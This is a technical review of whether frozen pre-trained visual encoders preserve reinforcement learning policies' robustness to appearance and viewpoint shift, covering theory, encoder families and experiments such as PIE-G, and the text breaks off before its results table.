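# Robustness of pre-trained visual representations to distribution shift in reinforcement learning policies

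## Visual policies, encoders and distribution shift

A visual policy is a controller, today almost always a neural network, that chooses actions based on camera images. Engineers use visual policies in robots, driving simulators and navigation agents, and train them by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and learns from a numerical reward, or by imitation of an expert. Distribution shift occurs when the images a policy receives in use differ systematically from its training images.

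In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained agents to find one object, such as a bed, in a simulated house. The agent receives a color image and picks one of five actions: move 25 centimeters forward, turn 30 degrees left or right, or tilt the camera up or down. It succeeds if the object is visible and within 1.5 meters within 200 steps. The researchers then changed the materials of the walls, floors and ceilings. The routes to the object stayed the same, but average success fell from 0.94 to 0.66.

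One proposed remedy is to process the policy's images with a computer vision network that has already been trained on millions or billions of varied pictures. Researchers disagree about how much this helps, for which kinds of change, and with which learning methods.

### Reinforcement learning from images

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. In the bed task, the state includes the agent's position and heading. The agent receives +10 for reaching the bed, −0.01 for every step, and +1 for each meter by which it reduces its straight-line distance to the bed. It tries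 to learn the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Model-free methods learn the policy or an estimate of future return directly, while model-based methods also learn to predict what happens next and use those predictions to plan or train.

A camera provides an image that depends on the state, and if several states can produce the same image, the problem is partially observable. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy et al., 2019) defined a simpler case, the block MDP. A hidden state s emits an observation x with probability q(x | s), and each observation can come from only one state. The observations therefore form separate blocks, one per state, and a perfect decoder exists that maps each observation to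 the state that produced it.

Du and colleagues used the block MDP to study exploration, and Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) used it to describe visual change in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. They consider a family of environments that share hidden states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, but each environment e has its own emission function qₑ. In their example of a dishwashing robot, new wallpaper in the kitchen changes the images but not the positions of the dishes or the dirt on them. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that one policy can be optimal across the whole family if some encoding maps all the different images of a state to the same features.

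Training may not find such an encoding even though one exists, because the agent only has pictures from the one or few houses it learns in. Zhang and colleagues concede that the problem becomes arbitrarily hard when the environments' pictures have nothing in common. Knowledge about which differences matter then has to come from elsewhere, and pre-training on outside images could be one source. The block assumption is also an idealization, because a blank wall seen from close up looks the same from many places in a house. *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2022) models each scene as partially observable and still describes the set of scenes as block MDPs, so the term often means little more than "same task, different pictures".

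### Kinds of change

Kirk and colleagues sort environments by whether the observations, starting states, dynamics or reward vary. In driving, for example, weather and time of day alter the observations, a different city alters the starting states, another road surface alters the dynamics, and a new destination alters the reward. Real rain changes how the road looks and makes it slippery, but a simulator can change only the road's appearance.

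An appearance shift changes how a scene looks but leaves the task, layout, physics and camera position unchanged. Changes in viewpoint need separate treatment because they affect a policy differently. Unlike new paint, a raised or tilted camera changes where objects appear in the image, so the policy must connect new image positions to the same actions. Some objects may also drop out of view. Zhang and colleagues list a moved sensor alongside new lighting as a case in which the physical dynamics stay the same, so their formalism treats a camera shift as just another emission function.

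A shift that seems to change only appearance can also change the distance to the goal. When Srivastava and colleagues swapped the goal object for another model of the same type, the walking distance to its surface changed by up to 0.49 meters.

A test is in-distribution if it uses the training conditions and out-of-distribution if it uses conditions absent from training. In a zero-shot evaluation, the policy faces new conditions without any further training or data from those conditions.

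### Encoder and policy head

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, write a visual policy as two functions. An encoder f turns the image o into features z = f(o), which are a list or grid of numbers. A much smaller policy head π turns the features into an action, a = π(z).

Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each adjustable number in the network to improve performance. In training from pixels, or learning from scratch, the gradient passes back through the head into the encoder, and both change. Any visual cue that helps in the training house can then shape the encoder, such as the color green if the bed always stands against a green wall.

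Freezing the encoder stops the gradient at z, so the head keeps learning while f stays fixed. In the bed-finding experiments, this cut the number of trainable parameters from 4.8 million to about 0.2 million. The policy can still depend on wall color, because the features may encode it and the head can use it. Some encoders described as frozen also still change in part. Yuan and colleagues, for example, fix the weights but let the running averages in the normalization layers update with the incoming images.

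A pre-trained encoder has already learned from images or video outside the task. It is also called a pre-trained visual representation (PVR) or pre-trained vision model (PVM). Fine-tuning continues its training on task data, and partial fine-tuning updates only some of its layers.

### Families of pre-trained encoder

Most encoders in this literature are ResNets or vision transformers. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and builds up larger patterns layer by layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 pixels wide, and uses attention to combine information from all the squares into the representation of each one. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes a vision transformer's two kinds of output. With 16-pixel squares, a 224 × 224 image yields 196 patch features,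 one per square, and a single [CLS] token that gathers information from the whole image. Patch features preserve the locations of objects. The [CLS] token is more compact, but a policy that uses only this token may lose the position of a small object.

The oldest pre-training method is supervised training on ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network learns to predict each photograph's category, and users then remove its final classification layer. Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, note that this training may conflict with control, because recognition benefits from features that ignore an object's pose, whereas controlling a robot hand requires information about the pose.

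Contrastive learning does without labels. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, introduced the version known as MoCo. It makes two altered copies of a photograph by random cropping, flipping and recoloring, and trains the encoder to match them against a large set of copies of other photographs. With q and k₊ as the features of the matching pair, the loss is

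−log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ],

where the sum runs over the match and all the non-matches and τ is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the two copies become more alike in feature space, so MoCo directly rewards some indifference to color.

DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, trains a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network for a different crop of the same image, without comparing it with other photographs. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, hence the name self-distillation. DINOv2 adds an objective for individual patches and has 1.1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) increased this to 6.7 billion, with a training set built around 1.7 billion images selected from a pool of roughly 17 billion. During long training, classification from the [CLS] token kept improving while the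 patch features became worse at outlining objects. This problem matters for control, and it shows that a higher ImageNet score does not guarantee better spatial information. DINOv3 addresses it by tying the pattern of similarities among patches to that of an earlier stage of training.

In masked autoencoding (MAE), the method of He, Chen and colleagues' *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), the encoder processes a random quarter of an image's patches, and a small decoder reconstructs the pixels of the rest. The decoder is discarded after pre-training. Because the target is the exact pixels, including their color, the objective does not reward the encoder for ignoring changes in surface color. *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control* (2022), known as MVP, used reinforcement learning to train policies on top of a frozen MAE encoder. Its successor, *Real-World Robot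 Learning with Masked Visual Pre-training* (2022), used a larger encoder on physical robots and switched to imitation learning, with 20 to 80 demonstrations per task. VC-1, a 2023 encoder by Majumdar and colleagues for robots and other embodied agents, also belongs to the MAE family.

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder on captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its caption receive similar features. Recent encoders of this type have been trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. Captions mostly name what is in a picture and seldom give exact positions, which is one reason to doubt that such features suit fine manipulation.

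R3M and VIP are ResNet encoders designed for robots. R3M was trained on varied videos of people. VIP was also trained on video, but its features are also meant to provide a reward signal that measures a robot's progress toward an image of the goal.

### Generalization gap and retention

The generalization gap is performance in training conditions minus performance in test conditions. Kirk and colleagues define it with expected return, but many robot studies use the success rate. Retention is success under shift divided by success in training conditions. Both measures can mislead, as three invented policies show.

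| Policy (invented numbers) | Success in the training house | Success after repainting | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Random | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The weak policy looks more robust on both measures, although the strong one finds the bed more than twice as often in the repainted house. The random policy has a perfect score because it doesn't use the image, so changing the image doesn't affect its performance.

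There is still a case for reporting the gap between training and test performance, because benchmark tasks seldom resemble the eventual job and a user may prefer a method whose performance will not collapse in deployment to one with a higher but less dependable score. Kirk and colleagues accept this argument but still treat test performance as the main measure and the gap as an additional one. The choice of measure matters in practice for frozen encoders, since an encoder that discards useful detail can lower success in training conditions and make retention look better.

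### Behavior cloning and reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence on pre-trained encoders comes from behavior cloning, which trains a policy to copy expert demonstrations. Hu and colleagues minimize ‖a − π(f(o))‖², the squared distance between the expert's action a and the policy's action, averaged over the demonstrations. In behavior cloning, each image is paired with the expert's action, whereas in reinforcement learning a policy must learn from delayed rewards which actions were good, and its own behavior determines which images it learns from next.

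Hu and colleagues compared 14 frozen encoders on 21 simulated manipulation tasks and found that the ranking changed with the learning method. R3M came first overall under behavior cloning but second to last when the policy learned by reinforcement from a reward computed in the encoder's own feature space. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the results were unstable. CLIP did very well on one set of tasks and worst on another, and a repeat with new random seeds changed R3M's success rate by around 25 percentage points. Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning is too noisy for ranking encoders and recommend the other two methods. This is sound advice for imitation learning, but those methods, though less noisy, don't measure how well an encoder works with ordinary reinforcement learning, which is what matters to someone deploying a policy trained that way. The study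 also didn't test visual shift, so its rankings don't measure robustness.

The scarcity of demonstrations is another reason for caution in applying behavior cloning results to reinforcement learning. Parisi and colleagues used 25 to 100 demonstrations per task in their physics-simulator experiments, far too few to learn a good encoder from scratch. A pre-trained encoder easily outperforms one learned from so little data, whether or not it resists shift. Srivastava and colleagues trained their agents for 300,000 steps, which gives an encoder learned from pixels a much better chance.

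Cloned policies and reinforcement learning policies also differ in how well they recover from mistakes. Experts rarely make mistakes, so if a repainted wall causes a cloned policy to take one wrong turn, it can end up somewhere that no demonstration covers. A reinforcement learning policy has taken many wrong turns in training and may recover. But it has also spent far longer in the same rooms, which gives it more opportunity to become dependent on their wallpaper. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger, so a robustness result means little unless the type of learner is known.

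### Three views of the encoder

Supporters of freezing the pre-trained encoder hold that features learned from large, varied image collections already change little when a scene's appearance changes, and that training on one task can only make them less general. Others would train the whole policy from pixels and get robustness from data augmentation, which alters the training images by shifting them, changing their colors or blending in other pictures. A third group considers a pre-trained encoder a good start, but would either fine-tune it or train a better way to select the features the task requires.

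## Why freezing a pre-trained encoder could preserve robustness

A policy can earn just as much reward by relying on a cue that merely accompanies the right one. Reward from a single scene therefore doesn't train an encoder to ignore the accidental cue, whereas varied pre-training images break up many such coincidences. Freezing a pre-trained encoder could therefore preserve its robustness. Stating this argument mathematically makes it precise and also shows where it fails.

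### Observational overfitting

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) defines observational overfitting as overfitting caused by parts of the observation that are irrelevant to the underlying task. In its example, an agent rewarded for moving right in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog trained on 47 levels and was tested on 11 others. Maps of the pixels that influenced its actions highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, because both change as the agent advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

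Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised mean test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The gain is modest, perhaps because other accidental cues remained. Clouds and background textures also scroll as the character moves, and the maps highlighted those too.

A small example shows why training doesn't remove such cues. Suppose the right action equals the agent's position x, and the observation has two parts, o₁, which always equals x, and o₂, which depends on the scene and happens to equal x in the training house. A linear policy a = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ is perfect in that house whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, and gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally until each is ½. In another house, where o₂ = −x, this policy outputs ½x − ½x = 0 wherever the agent stands. Training in both houses leaves only one solution, w₁ = 1 and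 w₂ = 0.

Song and colleagues prove more generally that, in one-step linear control, gradient descent from a random start cannot remove the policy's dependence on the irrelevant part of the observation, so a generalization gap must exist. In their experiments with longer tasks, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions. Adding linear layers shrank the gap even though it did not expand the set of functions the policy could represent, so the gap depends on how training proceeds as well as on the data.

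In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) show the benefit of variety in training with a simple platform game they built to change one visual factor at a time. They trained a small convolutional network from pixels with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard model-free algorithm, and tested it against purple, lime and indigo backgrounds. An agent trained against a black background lost 98.9% of its success rate in the test, while one trained against red, green and blue backgrounds lost 18.8%, although it had never seen any of the test colors.

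That result supports the first step of the argument, but the variety in this experiment came from the task's own images, without pre-training, so it supports data augmentation equally well. *SegDAC* (2025), which trained reinforcement learning agents on frozen features from a model that outlines objects, likewise reports that encoders learned from scratch easily overfit the training scene. Pre-training can supply variety that the robotics team doesn't have to foresee or render. However, it only discourages the encoder from relying on things that hurt the pre-training objective, which may not match the needs of control, as the example of object pose showed.

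### From moved features to lost reward

Cherepanov and colleagues prove a result that helps determine how much reward a policy that works well in its training scene can lose when someone repaints the walls. The result covers policies that act on the current image alone. Let πₑ(a | s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in hidden state s, averaged over the images that scene e can produce in that state. Running the image-based policy in scene e gives exactly the same distribution of states and actions as running πₑ on the hidden states. Repainting the walls is therefore equivalent to keeping the task and swapping the policy for a slightly different one.

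Next, we measure how much the two policies differ in a given state by the total variation distance between their action distributions, ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two policies assign to action i. If we draw one action from each policy and coordinate the draws so that they match as often as possible, this distance is the probability that the two actions differ. We assume that it is at most ε in every state and that every reward lies between 0 and R.

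Now run the old and new policies side by side from the same starting state. As long as they are together, they take different actions with probability at most ε per step. The probability that they have separated by step t, counting from zero, is at most (t + 1)ε. Before they separate they collect the same rewards, and afterward the new policy can fall behind by at most R per step. Adding up the discounted losses gives

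loss of return ≤ Σₜ γᵗ (t + 1) εR = εR / (1 − γ)².

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because mistakes compound. One copy accounts for the many steps at which the policy can go wrong, and the other for all the reward it can miss afterward. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the maximum possible return is 100. An ε of 0.001 allows a loss of 10. An ε of 0.01 allows a loss of 100, which is the most any policy could lose, so the bound is uninformative.

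In some tasks, one wrong action does end all further reward. A robot on a narrow ledge, for example, might earn 1 point per step until it makes one. If repainting causes a wrong action with probability 0.001 per step, the robot loses about 9 of its 100 points, and with probability 0.01 it loses about 50. An agent looking for a bed can usually turn back after a wrong turn, so it would lose much less.

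*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) proves a bound of the same form for an adversary who tampers with what the agent sees. Its constant, 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest absolute reward, is about twice as large because the paper allows negative rewards.

The last step connects ε to the encoder. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose the policy head has Lipschitz constant L, with changes in its output measured in total variation, and repainting moves the encoder's features by at most d in any state. Then ε ≤ Ld, and the loss is at most LdR/(1 − γ)². *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) combines the same two ingredients for policies that add random noise to their actions.

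In terms of this formula, the theoretical case for freezing is that varied pre-training makes d small and freezing stops task training from making it larger. But freezing does not reduce a d that is already large, and it does not limit L, because the head is still learning.

### Does feature distance explain the gap?

Total variation works well for policies that choose at random among a few actions. It is a poor measure for a robot controller that outputs one exact set of joint torques, since any change in those torques, however tiny, puts the two policies at the maximum distance of 1. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by assuming that reward changes smoothly with the action. If the dynamics and starting states stay the same, their bound on the gap over T + 1 steps is

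L_r · L_π · ϱ · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ),

where ϱ is the largest distance the features move, L_π is the head's Lipschitz constant and L_r measures how sharply reward responds to the action.

This bound grows with 1/(1 − γ) rather than its square, an apparent improvement that arises because Lyu and colleagues evaluate the original and disturbed actions along the same sequence of states. They count the reward lost immediately from a wrong action but not the reward lost later because of the states it leads to. For a walking robot that stumbles, the later loss may be far larger.

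They then tested six reinforcement learning methods on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMC-GB), in which simulated bodies learn to walk, balance or spin an object against a plain background. Each method trained for 500,000 steps. The researchers recorded its behavior in the clean scene, changed the colors or put a moving video behind the body, and measured how much the features and actions differed in the same states.

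DrQ, which trains from pixels with simple augmentation and generalizes poorly, generally had the largest feature distance. PIE-G, Yuan and colleagues' agent with a frozen ImageNet encoder, had a small one. So did SODA and SVEA, although both learn their encoders from the task's own images, with stronger augmentation or an added consistency objective. Small feature distance therefore goes with good generalization in most of these tests, but an encoder does not have to be frozen or pre-trained to keep that distance small.

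The task in which the simulated walker only had to stand was an exception to this pattern. Changed colors and the harder videos changed DrQ's features less than PIE-G's but changed DrQ's actions more. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to DrQ's head amplifying small differences. On a related walking task with video backgrounds, the largest ratio of squared action change to squared feature change was 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G.

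Another, simpler problem with comparing feature distances is that they depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the head's first-layer weights by ten leaves the policy's behavior unchanged but makes its feature distance ten times larger. The distance is therefore meaningful only alongside the head's sensitivity. Lyu and colleagues themselves suggest that the change in actions may be the better measure.

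Their experiments also can't show that feature distance causes the gap, because the six methods differ in many other ways. An experiment that changed only the distance would be better evidence. Their conclusion that feature distance is the only factor a designer can control is too strong, since a designer can also make the head less sensitive, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

Later theory concentrates on the actions. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) states a bound proportional to ε² instead of ε, which would make small changes in behavior almost harmless. A task with a single decision contradicts this bound. One action leads to a reward of 1 at the next step, the other leads to no reward, and γ = 0.5. A policy that always chose correctly in training but errs with probability 0.1 after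 the shift loses 0.05, while the formula allows a loss of at most 0.02.

The proof leaves out the loss at the first step where the two policies disagree. The linear bound still supports the practical advice to train the policy to act alike on original and altered images. Sun and colleagues measure disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) gives a version in which the loss grows with the square root of that divergence, as the linear bound implies.

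### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) show in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* how further training can harm an encoder that is already good, an effect they call feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the fine-tuning data more than those of other inputs, and the head then fits only the changed features.

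Freezing the encoder preserves robustness in a simple example with two inputs. Suppose the correct output is y = x₁ + x₂ and the pre-trained encoder computes exactly this sum. The head multiplies the sum by a single number w, which starts at 0. Every training example has x₂ = 0. With the encoder frozen, training raises w to 1, so the model correctly predicts 1 for the unseen input (0, 1).

Fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder's own weights, b₁ and b₂, which both start at 1. Since x₂ is always 0 in training, b₂ receives no gradient and stays at 1. The prediction on training data is w·b₁·x₁, so w and b₁ both change until w·b₁ = 1. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), w² − b₁² stays at its initial value of 0 − 1 = −1, so b₁² = w² + 1. Combining the two conditions gives w²(w² + 1) = 1, so w ≈ 0.786 and b₁ ≈ 1.272. The model now fits the training data perfectly,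 but it predicts w·b₂ ≈ 0.79 for (0, 1) instead of 1.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens generally in two-layer linear models. Their result assumes that the pre-trained features are good enough, that the head starts far from the right one, and that some test inputs lie outside the span of the training data. Under these conditions, the fine-tuned model has some error outside that span throughout training. Stopping early therefore doesn't solve the problem, but a better starting head can. In the example, a head that starts at w = 1 makes no error on the training data, so fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged and the prediction for (0, 1) stays correct. This suggests training the head first with the encoder frozen, then fine-tuning everything.

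The idea was tested on image classifiers under ten kinds of distribution shift, including photographs of bear species and satellite images of continents that were not in the training data.

| Training method | Average accuracy in-distribution | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, trained head | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

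The frozen encoder beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets that closely resemble the training data. With a weaker MoCo encoder, however, full fine-tuning did better under shift, scoring 71% against 66% on a set of animal photographs. Freezing thus helped when the features were good and the shift was large, as the theory predicts. But the best method in the table updates the encoder in its final step.

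These were classifiers trained on fixed sets of labeled images. Behavior cloning is fairly similar, but a reinforcement learning agent keeps changing its own training data, and its head usually has several layers. A more basic difference is that x₂ helps determine the correct answer in the example above, whereas wall color shouldn't affect a robot's actions.

We can rework the example so that the correct output is y = x₁, x₂ is the wall color, and the pre-trained feature is x₁ alone. If the color stays at 0 throughout training, fine-tuning leaves b₂ at 0, so the output still doesn't depend on color. A deep network has less protection because it processes every color with the same weights. But fine-tuning harms even the simple model if the color varies in step with x₁, as the timer did in Sonic. With x₂ = x₁ throughout training, gradient flow ends at w ≈ 0.71, b₁ ≈ 1.21 and b₂ ≈ 0.21. Each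 unit of color then changes the output by about 0.15, compared with 0 for a frozen encoder and 0.5 for the linear policy learned from zero.

That is the best case for freezing, and it depends entirely on the quality of the feature. Suppose instead that the pre-trained feature is x₁ + x₂, which already includes the color, and that the color stays at 0 in training. The correct output for (0, 1) is now 0, but the frozen model outputs 1 and the fine-tuned model outputs 0.79. Fine-tuning, which did worse in the earlier case, does slightly better here.

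### Invariance and information

Like the generalization gap, the return bound concerns only the change in performance, not its level. An encoder that outputs the same numbers for every image has d = 0, so a policy built on it performs no worse when the walls change color, but that policy can't tell a bed from a door. An encoder for control has to discard what varies between scenes and keep what the task requires. These requirements can conflict, because an encoder that ignores color helps when the walls change but leaves the policy unable to pick out a red mug when told to fetch it.

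*Observations Meet Actions* (2025) gives a formal measure of the information an encoder loses. Let C be the hidden context that good control depends on, O the observations and Z the encoder's output. The "encoder gap" is I(C; O) − I(C; Z), where I is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. The gap is zero if the encoder keeps everything the observations reveal about C. For the constant encoder, I(C; Z) is zero and the gap is as large as possible. The paper treats learning as an information bottleneck, a trade-off that rewards information about C and penalizes information about O in general. Pre-training on ImageNet or with DINO also produces some trade-off of this kind, but without using the robot's task.

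*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) found that freezing a DINOv2 encoder instead of fine-tuning it cut policies' average success from 97.0% to 77.2% on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with demonstrations to imitate. The frozen encoder did slightly worse than a vision transformer trained from scratch, which reached 78.1%. A probe for action-relevant detail in the features explained 81% of the variance after fine-tuning and 24% with the frozen encoder. These scores don't measure robustness to visual shift, but a frozen policy would have to lose about 20 points less than the fine-tuned one under shift to match its success rate.

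Reinforcement learning on frozen features may do poorly even when the features contain all the information the policy needs. Arnold and Sha (2023), in *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*, studied a game in which a block must jump when it is 14 pixels from an obstacle. They trained an encoder with PPO on 70 versions of the game, froze it, and trained new heads on 70 other versions. A linear readout of the frozen features gave the correct action every time. Yet reinforcement learning on those features did worse than learning from scratch, while fine-tuning the encoder worked. Fine-tuning grouped states that call for the same action, which makes the right policy easier to find.

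The fine-tuned features were also more robust to image rotations of up to 12 degrees. This is a counterexample to any general claim that freezing preserves robustness, but a limited one, because rotation moves objects around in the image and so isn't an appearance shift, and the encoder had only seen one simple game. In the same study, a frozen ImageNet encoder beat learning from scratch at indoor navigation, and fine-tuning it brought no clear improvement.

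The head can also cause trouble by reacting strongly to a small leftover trace of wall color. In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) examined how features move when a scene's appearance changes. In their platform game, nearly all the movement lay along the ten directions in which the features had varied most during training. They found a similar pattern in a frozen DINOv2 encoder under mild to moderate shifts. The head has probably learned to use these directions, so it may mistake a new background for a change in the agent's situation.

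They add random noise along those directions while the policy trains, so that it learns to tolerate such movement. This improved performance under shift without changing the training images or the encoder's architecture. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* instead uses policy networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. This directly reduces L in the return bound, but a head that can't respond sharply to nuisances may also struggle where the task needs a sharp response.

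In the bed-finding experiments of Srivastava and colleagues, success depended heavily on what the encoder had learned before it was frozen. At the first level of their series of altered houses, a PPO agent trained from pixels succeeded in 52% of attempts. The success rate was 72% with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, 35% with frozen MAE, and at most 47% with frozen I-JEPA, which is trained to predict the features of hidden image regions. MAE's pixel-reconstruction objective could explain its poor result, but not I-JEPA's, because I-JEPA doesn't reconstruct pixels.

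## Early evidence that frozen encoders help

The first experiments to support freezing, from 2018 and 2020, used encoders that were each trained for one vision problem. Later experiments used general-purpose encoders such as ImageNet classifiers. PIE-G, the frozen-encoder agent from 2022, was the first prominent attempt to show that a general-purpose encoder makes reinforcement learning robust to appearance shift.

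### Mid-level vision

*Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies* (Sax, Emi and colleagues, 2018) used PPO to train policies on features from 20 existing networks, which were kept frozen. The networks had learned from four million pictures of building interiors, and each solved a single problem, such as estimating distance, finding edges or classifying objects. "Mid-level" refers to features that lie between raw pixels and decisions. The agents trained in Gibson, a simulator made from scans of real buildings, where they had to find a wooden crate, explore, or reach given coordinates without hitting anything. They were then tested in different buildings.

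Agents that learned from pixels rarely did better in the test buildings than "blind" agents, which received the same fixed image at every step. On every task, several frozen encoders did significantly better than learning from pixels, even though the researchers had tuned the training settings for the pixel-trained agents. The best encoder depended on the task. Object classification features worked best for finding the crate, distance features worked best for exploring, and neither did well at the other task.

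New buildings differ in layout as well as appearance, so these results mix two kinds of shift. A second simulator, based on the video game Doom, better isolated the effect of wall textures. At first, only the agents with frozen encoders generalized. When the researchers added randomized training textures that resembled the test textures, the difference disappeared. The encoders seem to have helped there by providing visual variety, which training data can also provide if the designer knows roughly what visual changes to expect.

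Chen, Sax and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations*, applied the idea to a simulated robot arm. They used TD3, a model-free algorithm for continuous actions, with hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the arm ended up. They tested the agents with table, floor or background colors absent from training. Some agents also trained with domain randomization, which varies the textures.

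| Features | Randomized textures in training | Reach a target: training / test | Pick and place: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from pixels | No | 100% / 4% | 0% / 0% |
| Learned from pixels | Yes | 70% / 20% | 0% / 0% |
| Frozen, image segmentation | No | 100% / 88% | 100% / 92% |
| Frozen, surface normals | No | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Surface normals are the directions that visible surfaces face, so an encoder trained to predict them should learn to ignore paint. But these encoders were trained on images from the robot simulator. The table therefore shows that a suitable frozen encoder can help, but not that one trained on images from elsewhere would help as much.

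For navigation, Chen and colleagues used encoders that had not been trained in the simulator. They trained policies in one simulated building and ran them on a wheeled robot in two real ones. Across 594 runs, including those of the baselines, agents using the encoders' mid-level features completed about 70% of their routes. Agents trained from pixels completed 40%, no better than agents with no visual input. However, the encoders had been trained on real interiors, so the move to real buildings may have been a smaller shift for the encoders than for the policies.

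### Competence without shift

In 2022, Parisi and colleagues trained policies by behavior cloning on frozen features from general-purpose encoders and compared them with policies that received the simulator's true state, such as the positions of objects and joints. In indoor navigation, policies using MoCo features performed as well as those using the true state. In the three sets of physics-simulator tasks, no encoder's standard output matched the true state. However, combining features from several layers was competitive with or better than the true state in both navigation and the physics tasks. Early layers suited the physics tasks, while later layers suited navigation.

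Pre-training on images from the simulators was not clearly better than pre-training on ImageNet, and it was worse on the physics tasks. The simulator images came from the same expert runs as the demonstrations, so they were probably not very varied. Still, the result weakened the objection that photographs of dogs and cars are too unlike a robot's surroundings to be useful.

These experiments mostly measured competence in familiar scenes, and Hu and colleagues later showed that rankings of encoders change with the learning method. In the one experiment that bears on appearance shift, Parisi and colleagues retrained MoCo with either recoloring or cropping as the only image alteration. Recoloring alone gave worse policies in every domain except the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies to control, while cropping alone gave the best average. Training an encoder to ignore color seems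 to worsen ordinary control.

### How PIE-G works

PIE-G uses a frozen ResNet-18 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. A ResNet has four groups of layers, which Yuan and colleagues call layers 1 to 4, and PIE-G takes the output of layer 2. The agent receives the last three camera frames at 84 × 84 pixels. The encoder turns each frame separately into an 11 × 11 grid with 128 numbers at each position. PIE-G combines the three grids, flattens the result into one list and feeds it to a trainable layer at the start of the policy head.

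The head learns with DrQ-v2, a model-free algorithm that needs no demonstrations. It trains an actor, which chooses actions, and two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, which estimate the return that follows an action. With zₜ as the features at step t, each critic Qₖ minimizes the average of

(Qₖ(zₜ, aₜ) − y)², where y = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ minⱼ Q̄ⱼ(zₜ₊ₙ, aₜ₊ₙ).

The target y adds n rewards the agent received to an estimate of all later rewards. Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ are delayed copies of the critics, and using the smaller of their estimates counteracts the critics' tendency to overestimate the value of actions. The actor minimizes the average of −minₖ Qₖ(zₜ, π(zₜ) + noise), so it moves toward actions for which even the lower of the two critics' estimates is high. The noise makes the actor explore.

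DrQ-v2 already shifts its training images by a few pixels. On the DeepMind Control tasks, PIE-G also blends an image o with an unrelated picture I to get αo + (1 − α)I. A second loss term then trains the critics to give the blended image the value computed from the clean one. Yuan and colleagues took this approach from earlier work, including SVEA, PIE-G's strongest rival, which learns its encoder from pixels. In PIE-G, the blending trains only the head.

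### Moving backgrounds

The main test was DMC-GB, the benchmark of simulated bodies in front of changing backgrounds. The agents trained for 500,000 steps against a plain background. In the "easy" test, a moving video replaced that background. In the "hard" test, the videos were busier and the ground disappeared. The comparison also included TLDA, another method that trains from pixels with strong augmentation. Scores are average returns, with a maximum of 1,000.

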